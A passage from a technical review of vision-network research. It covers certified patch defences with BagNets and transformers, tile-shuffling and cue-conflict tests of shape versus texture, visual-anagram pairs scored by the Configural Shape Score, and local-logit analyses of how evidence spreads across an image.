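The early BagNet defences had low accuracy partly because of how researchers trained and used the network. The PatchCURE study later trained three BagNets with a modern recipe, including a 45-pixel version. Its ResNet-50, trained with the same recipe, scored 80.1%. The table also includes the transformer limited to 32-pixel blocks and the version with only global layers.

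| Network | Undefended | Clean, with PatchCURE | Certified, 2% | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 67.3% | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 73.0% | 70.8% | 42.2% | 136.8 |
| BagNet with 45-pixel patches | 74.7% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 132.5 |
| Transformer, 32-pixel blocks | 72.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Transformer, whole image | 83.7% | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

With the same 17-pixel patches, certified accuracy is 18 points higher than PatchGuard's. The study doesn't separate the effects of training and double masking. BagNet-33's undefended accuracy is about six points higher than the 2019 original's, and it now trails a ResNet-50 with equally modern training by seven points, down from nine. The transformer limited to blocks of almost the same size scores about the same as BagNet-33, although vision transformers normally also receive the position of each patch.

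Allowing the transformer to combine information from the whole image adds 11 points of clean accuracy and 15 points of certified accuracy, but makes the defence about 80 times slower. A small receptive field makes a guarantee quick to compute because the slow layers run only once, but the model gets more images wrong even without an attack. For a camera that must process a hundred images per second on one such graphics card, local features are still the practical way to get a certificate. When a system can spend half a second on each image, there is little reason to accept the lower accuracy.

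## Testing newer networks for sensitivity to arrangement

Whole-image networks can combine distant parts of a photograph but may still ignore how those parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge's 2019 tests don't show whether newer networks do so, because texturising worked only for the VGG family and covering parts of an image can itself cause errors. Later researchers often used a simpler test, cutting a photograph into tiles, shuffling them and measuring how much accuracy remained.

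### Shuffled tiles

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared convolutional networks with DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, using ImageNet photographs whose patches had been shuffled. DeiT kept more of its accuracy than the convolutional networks did, and a version without position embeddings was even more robust to shuffling.

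DeiT's accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid was 14 by 14, the same grid the transformer uses to divide the image into patches. That shuffle moves whole patches intact, while most other grids cut through them, so part of the loss on those other grids must come from damage to the patches. Transformers also tolerate damage that leaves the remaining patches in place. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches at random, a small DeiT still classified 70% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. DeiT's advantage on shuffled images may therefore be partly a general tolerance of damaged images.

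*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) avoids the damage by using only tiles that contain whole patches. It also reports that when a transformer trains on shuffled images, the features that survive shuffling are useful for classification, but relying on them makes the network less robust.

Burgert and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison that included people. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, 800 in all, and made four altered versions of each photograph. Two had their tiles shuffled, one in a 3×3 grid and one in a 6×6 grid, another had its fine texture smoothed away, and the last had its colour removed. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in a single version, for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 category names or "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the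 probabilities of all ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5.

The last three columns of the table give accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with their captions.

| Viewer | Accuracy on originals | Kept, 3×3 shuffle | Kept, 6×6 shuffle | Kept, texture smoothed |
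|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 85.6% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT | 92.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| DeiT | 93.2% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

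Shuffling large tiles does little harm to accuracy. Under the 3×3 shuffle, ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy with basic training and 94% with modern training. Shuffling smaller tiles does much more harm, but the effect depends heavily on training. Under the 6×6 shuffle, ResNet-50 keeps 28% with basic training and 62% with modern training, while ConvNeXtV2 keeps 65% and people keep 76%.

The 0.5 threshold makes the gap between networks and people look larger than it is. A network that ranks the right category first with a probability of 0.4 gets no credit, while people only had to pick the right name. When Burgert and colleagues counted the top-ranked category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% under the 6×6 shuffle, the modern version kept 67%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people.

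Modern training may also have prepared the networks for this test. Several recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, creating straight seams like those in a shuffled image. The four convolutional networks that Burgert and colleagues list as trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 65% under the 6×6 shuffle, and the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. These networks differ in many other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some training methods resemble the alterations they test.

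The choice of photographs is another limitation. The researchers mainly used the validation images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Confidently classified images probably contain more evidence than the network needs, so it can lose some without changing its answer. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% under the 6×6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing, compared with 28% and 80% on the selected images, although telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than telling 16 apart. The classes that survived shuffling best included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which all have a repeating pattern that fits inside a tile.

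### Objections to the cue-conflict test

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6×6 shuffle than from smoothing, which seems at odds with the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018. Burgert and colleagues think the cue-conflict images used in the 2018 experiment partly explain the discrepancy, and they raise three objections to that experiment.

The style transfer used to make these images carries over colours, contours and pieces of silhouette from the source photograph, as well as texture. A network that classifies an aeroplane with clock texture as a clock may therefore be responding to parts of a clock face.

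Second, style transfer fills the background as well as the object, which matters for a network that averages over positions. If the outline of a cat crosses 15 of the 49 positions in the final grid and elephant skin covers all 49, more than three times as many positions contain evidence for "elephant" as for "cat". Doshi and colleagues found independent support for this objection when they measured the shape bias of 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the background texture removed. Scores rose substantially, by about as much as training on stylised images raises them, although the networks had not changed.

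Third, people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues therefore used written names instead.

The set is also less varied than its size suggests. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that the 1,280 test images combine only 160 shape images and 48 texture images. Each texture image therefore appears in an average of about 27 of them, so one ambiguous source image can affect many results.

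Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network might classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, yet lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs without texture. Their experiment measures reliance, but it didn't suppress the two cues equally. In a check with almost the same settings, smoothing left 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect the shuffle's stronger effect on the images. The results show that ResNet-50 can classify most of these images with much less texture, but they are weaker evidence about which cue it relies on more.

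### What shuffling does to a bag of features

Even a bag-of-features network can lose accuracy under a shuffle, because its windows change wherever they cross a seam. How many windows survive depends on the size of the tiles. For a window $q$ pixels wide and a $g \times g$ grid with tiles $t$ pixels wide, the share of windows that lie wholly inside one tile is

$$\left(\frac{g\,(t-q+1)}{224-q+1}\right)^2$$

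This counts every possible window position in a 224-pixel image, and it gives the following shares for the three BagNets:

| Window | 3×3 shuffle, 74-pixel tiles | 6×6 shuffle, 37-pixel tiles | 8×8 shuffle, 28-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels (BagNet-9) | 84% | 65% | 55% |
| 17 pixels (BagNet-17) | 70% | 37% | 21% |
| 33 pixels (BagNet-33) | 43% | 2% | 0% |

BagNet-33 can't use order beyond 33 pixels, but a 6×6 shuffle would still change nearly all of its windows, so it should lose accuracy, perhaps a lot. The loss would be smaller than the table suggests, because a window that crosses a seam by a pixel or two keeps most of its content. Burgert and colleagues didn't test a BagNet, so their results don't show whether ResNet-50's drop to 28% is larger than the drop for a model that can't use global arrangement.

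The 6×6 shuffle also breaks up the parts of objects. The 70-pixel-wide bicycle wheel in the earlier example would fit in a 74-pixel tile if it lay in the right place, but 37-pixel tiles must cut it into several pieces. A network that counts wheels regardless of their position would then fail, as would one that needs the whole bicycle. Burgert and colleagues accordingly describe the 3×3 shuffle as a test of global shape and the 6×6 shuffle as a test of local shape.

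Seams can lower accuracy even when the image isn't shuffled. Burgert and colleagues took the two-pixel-wide seams from shuffled images and laid them over the original photographs. The table shows how much accuracy three networks kept on these images and on shuffled ones.

| Network | 4×4, lines only | 4×4, shuffled | 8×8, lines only | 8×8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
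| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

On the 4×4 grid, lines alone lower the modern ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points, most of the 16 it loses in the full shuffle. On the 8×8 grid, lines barely affect ConvNeXtV2's accuracy, but shuffling the tiles lowers it by 65 points. Lines can't explain that loss, but damage to local parts could, since a 33-pixel window doesn't fit inside a 28-pixel tile.

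If modern networks keep about 94% of their accuracy under a 3×3 shuffle, they don't need the original arrangement of large tiles to classify most of these photographs. But they may still use it when it is available. People keep 96.5% under the same shuffle, yet they are very good at recognising objects by shape. To find out whether a network can use arrangement, researchers need images that can't be classified from local content alone.

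### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues made such images in pairs. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 square tiles, but one arrangement shows, say, a wolf and the other an elephant. If a network recognises both, it must be using information that changes when the tiles are rearranged.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. At every step, the program views the unfinished image in two arrangements. It estimates which noise to remove to make the first look like a wolf and the second like an elephant, moves the second estimate back into the first arrangement and combines the two. With $z$ for the unfinished image, $\Pi$ for the rearrangement and $\epsilon$ for the model's noise estimate, the combined estimate is

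$$\epsilon(z, \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon(\Pi z, \text{elephant})$$

Each tile is therefore a compromise that fits both animals. The prompts ask for a painting in black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface do little to identify the animal. The nine categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs of which a network recognises both images. For $N$ pairs, with images $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$, correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, and the network's answer $f$,

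$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_i^{(1)}\big)=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f\big(x_i^{(2)}\big)=y_i^{(2)}\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Guessing independently among nine categories gives 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that depended only on the set of tiles would score 0, because it would answer "wolf" both times or "elephant" both times. It could still get half of the individual images right, which is why the score requires both answers to be right.

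The main test has 72 pairs. DINOv2 is a transformer trained without labels, and SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 | CSS | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
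| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. High ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't require much of the ability that CSS measures. With 72 pairs, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, far less than the gap between these two networks. Doshi and colleagues also repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones across all 86 networks.

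Moving the tiles creates new patterns where they meet, and the BagNets also check whether a local model can recognise the animals from these seams alone. After the test crops each 256-pixel picture to 224 pixels, about three quarters of BagNet-33's possible windows cross a seam. BagNet-33 still recognised only four pairs, when guessing would give about one, so small details at the seams are evidently not enough to identify the animals.

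The crop removes 16 pixels from each side, and different tiles lie along the edge in each arrangement, so the two inputs in a pair contain slightly different pixels. The low BagNet scores suggest that this difference rarely reveals the answer.

CSS also depends on how well a network recognises black-and-grey paintings. If a network recognised each picture independently with probability $p$, its score would be $p^2$, so ViT-B/16's score would correspond to recognising 49% of single pictures and SigLIP's to 88%. A network that uses arrangement well could still score poorly because it has seen only photographs. SigLIP learned from a very large collection of web images, probably including many paintings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with low scores can recognise single anagram pictures, so unfamiliar texture isn't the main problem. This makes it less likely that style alone explains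 the low scores, but it doesn't show how much of SigLIP's lead comes from familiarity with such pictures.

SigLIP also classified pictures differently, by comparing each one with written category names. For most of the other networks, Doshi and colleagues scored each category by its highest-scoring ImageNet class. "Lizard" had 11 classes and "bunny" three, which may have favoured some categories over others.

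A network can prefer contours to texture and still use only short pieces of contour, so increasing its shape bias doesn't necessarily increase its CSS. Training on stylised images, training against adversarial attacks and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all increased shape bias but had little or no effect on CSS. Across the 86 networks, the two measures have a correlation of 0.64.

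CSS also predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the object more than on the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. The networks with high scores often had far more training data, which may improve all of these abilities without one causing another.

### Relative positions and long-range attention

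The way a transformer represents position seems to matter a great deal for anagrams. The standard ViT-B/16 uses learned position embeddings. Rotary position embedding instead rotates the lists $q$ and $k$ that determine how much one patch attends to another, by an angle that depends on each patch's position. In one dimension, with $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$,

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot(R_{n-m}\,k)$$

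The positions affect the result only through their difference, $n-m$. The result is therefore the same for a wheel at position 3 and a frame at position 5 as for a wheel at position 8 and a frame at position 10. With ordinary embeddings, a network has to learn this regularity from examples.

Doshi and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 models with rotary embeddings scored between 48.6% and 52.8% on anagrams, about twice the standard model's 23.6%. A ViT-B/16 with another kind of relative position information scored 38.9%. All of these models learned from labels, so a network doesn't need captions or self-supervised training to do fairly well on anagrams. The training recipes may also have differed, which could explain part of the gain. In *SeqPE*, the choice of position encoding changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, so relative position information seems to help much less on ImageNet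 than on anagrams.

Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in DINOv2-B/14, one layer at a time, to see where in a network the arrangement of parts matters. This network cuts a 224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns. In the other, it could attend only to patches farther away. The class token, an extra element that gathers information for the final answer, could always attend to everything.

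Removing long-range attention from a middle layer sharply reduced CSS and changed the class token, while removing short-range attention had little effect. Losing long-range attention mattered less in early and late layers, and the standard ViT-B/16 depended on it less throughout. The researchers also tested four sizes of DINOv2 by removing long-range attention from all layers before or after a given point, and again found the most damage in the middle.

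However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of attention connections. Of the 256 patches, at most 13 lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. The "nearby only" condition therefore removes about 95% of the connections and the "distant only" condition about 5%, so some of the difference in damage could come from the number of connections removed instead of their length. Letting each patch attend to 13 random patches from across the image would be a useful control. The weaker effect on ViT-B/16, which faced nearly the same restrictions, does suggest that DINOv2 makes more use of distant patches.

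Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score. The layer-by-layer experiment doesn't establish that it is sufficient, since every other layer could still use short-range attention.

They also compared the features that networks produce for different pairs of pictures. Some pairs had the same tiles but different animals, some had the same animal but different tiles, and some differed in both. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large caption-trained transformer with the same score as SigLIP, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar features. Just past the middle layers, the animal began to affect similarity, and by the last layers shared tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained the most similar through the last layers. A bag-of-features network would behave the same way, although ResNet-50's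 12 recognised pairs show that it has some sensitivity to arrangement.

### How far evidence spreads across the grid

Karjauv's test of local logits works for both transformers and convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask. It compares the top predictions in the background, outside the labelled object's bounding box, before and after the object is covered.

The table gives Karjauv's results for all five networks, two of which, Swin and MaxViT, use self-attention. It shows how often the top prediction at object positions was the correct class, and in what share of images this was true of at least one background position.

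| Network | Object positions correct | Background, object visible | Background, object covered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% | 5.8 |
| EfficientNet | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% | 30.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% | 20.5 |
| Swin | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% | 53.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% | 52.4 |

In BagNet-33, a patch wholly outside the box would keep the same scores. In Swin and MaxViT, more than half of the images lost all correct background predictions, so much of the evidence for those predictions must have come from the object. The drops were smaller in the convolutional networks, which is consistent with receptive fields whose influence fades with distance. Not all of the drop reflects mixing over long distances, because the window of a background position next to the object can include part of the object.

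The remaining predictions come from context. After Karjauv covered the object, MaxViT still predicted the right class somewhere in the background of 98% of photographs labelled "basketball", probably because of the players and the court.

Covering part of an image can also create misleading evidence. For some classes, ResNet-50 assigned the correct class to background positions more often once the object was hidden. The rate for garden spiders rose from 33% to 67%. Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider from one such photograph. The network then correctly classified the background positions as "spider web", but adding the mask to this spiderless picture switched some of them to "garden spider", so the mask itself caused the error, at least in that image. When Karjauv covered the background instead, the share of correct object positions changed by less than two percentage points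 in all five networks.

The local logits also indicate how often averaging may hide evidence. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, MaxViT classifies only 23.3% of images correctly, but the right class ranks first at one or more of the 49 positions in 56.9%. This gap suggests that many errors arise when the network averages its local evidence, although the network could not easily reach 56.9% accuracy, since 49 positions give it many chances to name the right class.

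Karjauv tested whether a network does better when it can combine evidence non-linearly after averaging, by training an 18-layer ResNet once with the usual linear classifier and once with a three-layer classifier. In the terms used for BagNet, the three-layer classifier adds interaction without order. It raised the ResNet's top-1 accuracy only from 70.5% to 71.4%, and lowered a small transformer's from 70.3% to 70.1%. The final features of both networks can already draw on most of the image, so the networks may have done the useful combining before averaging.

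In the ResNet, however, the share of object positions classified correctly fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the three-layer classifier relied on combinations of features that no single position contained. Its per-position scores also no longer average to the image's logits, so they are a less reliable guide to the decision.

A network can spread information across an image without using the arrangement of its parts. Karjauv also tested a ViT-B/16, in which covering the object reduced correct background predictions from 86.2% to 24.4% of images, an even larger drop than in Swin. Yet the label-trained ViT-B/16 that Doshi and colleagues tested recognised only 17 of 72 anagram pairs. The two studies may have used different weights, but the architecture is the same. Self-attention can pass to every position the information that the picture contains fur and a muzzle, without recording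 where either one is.
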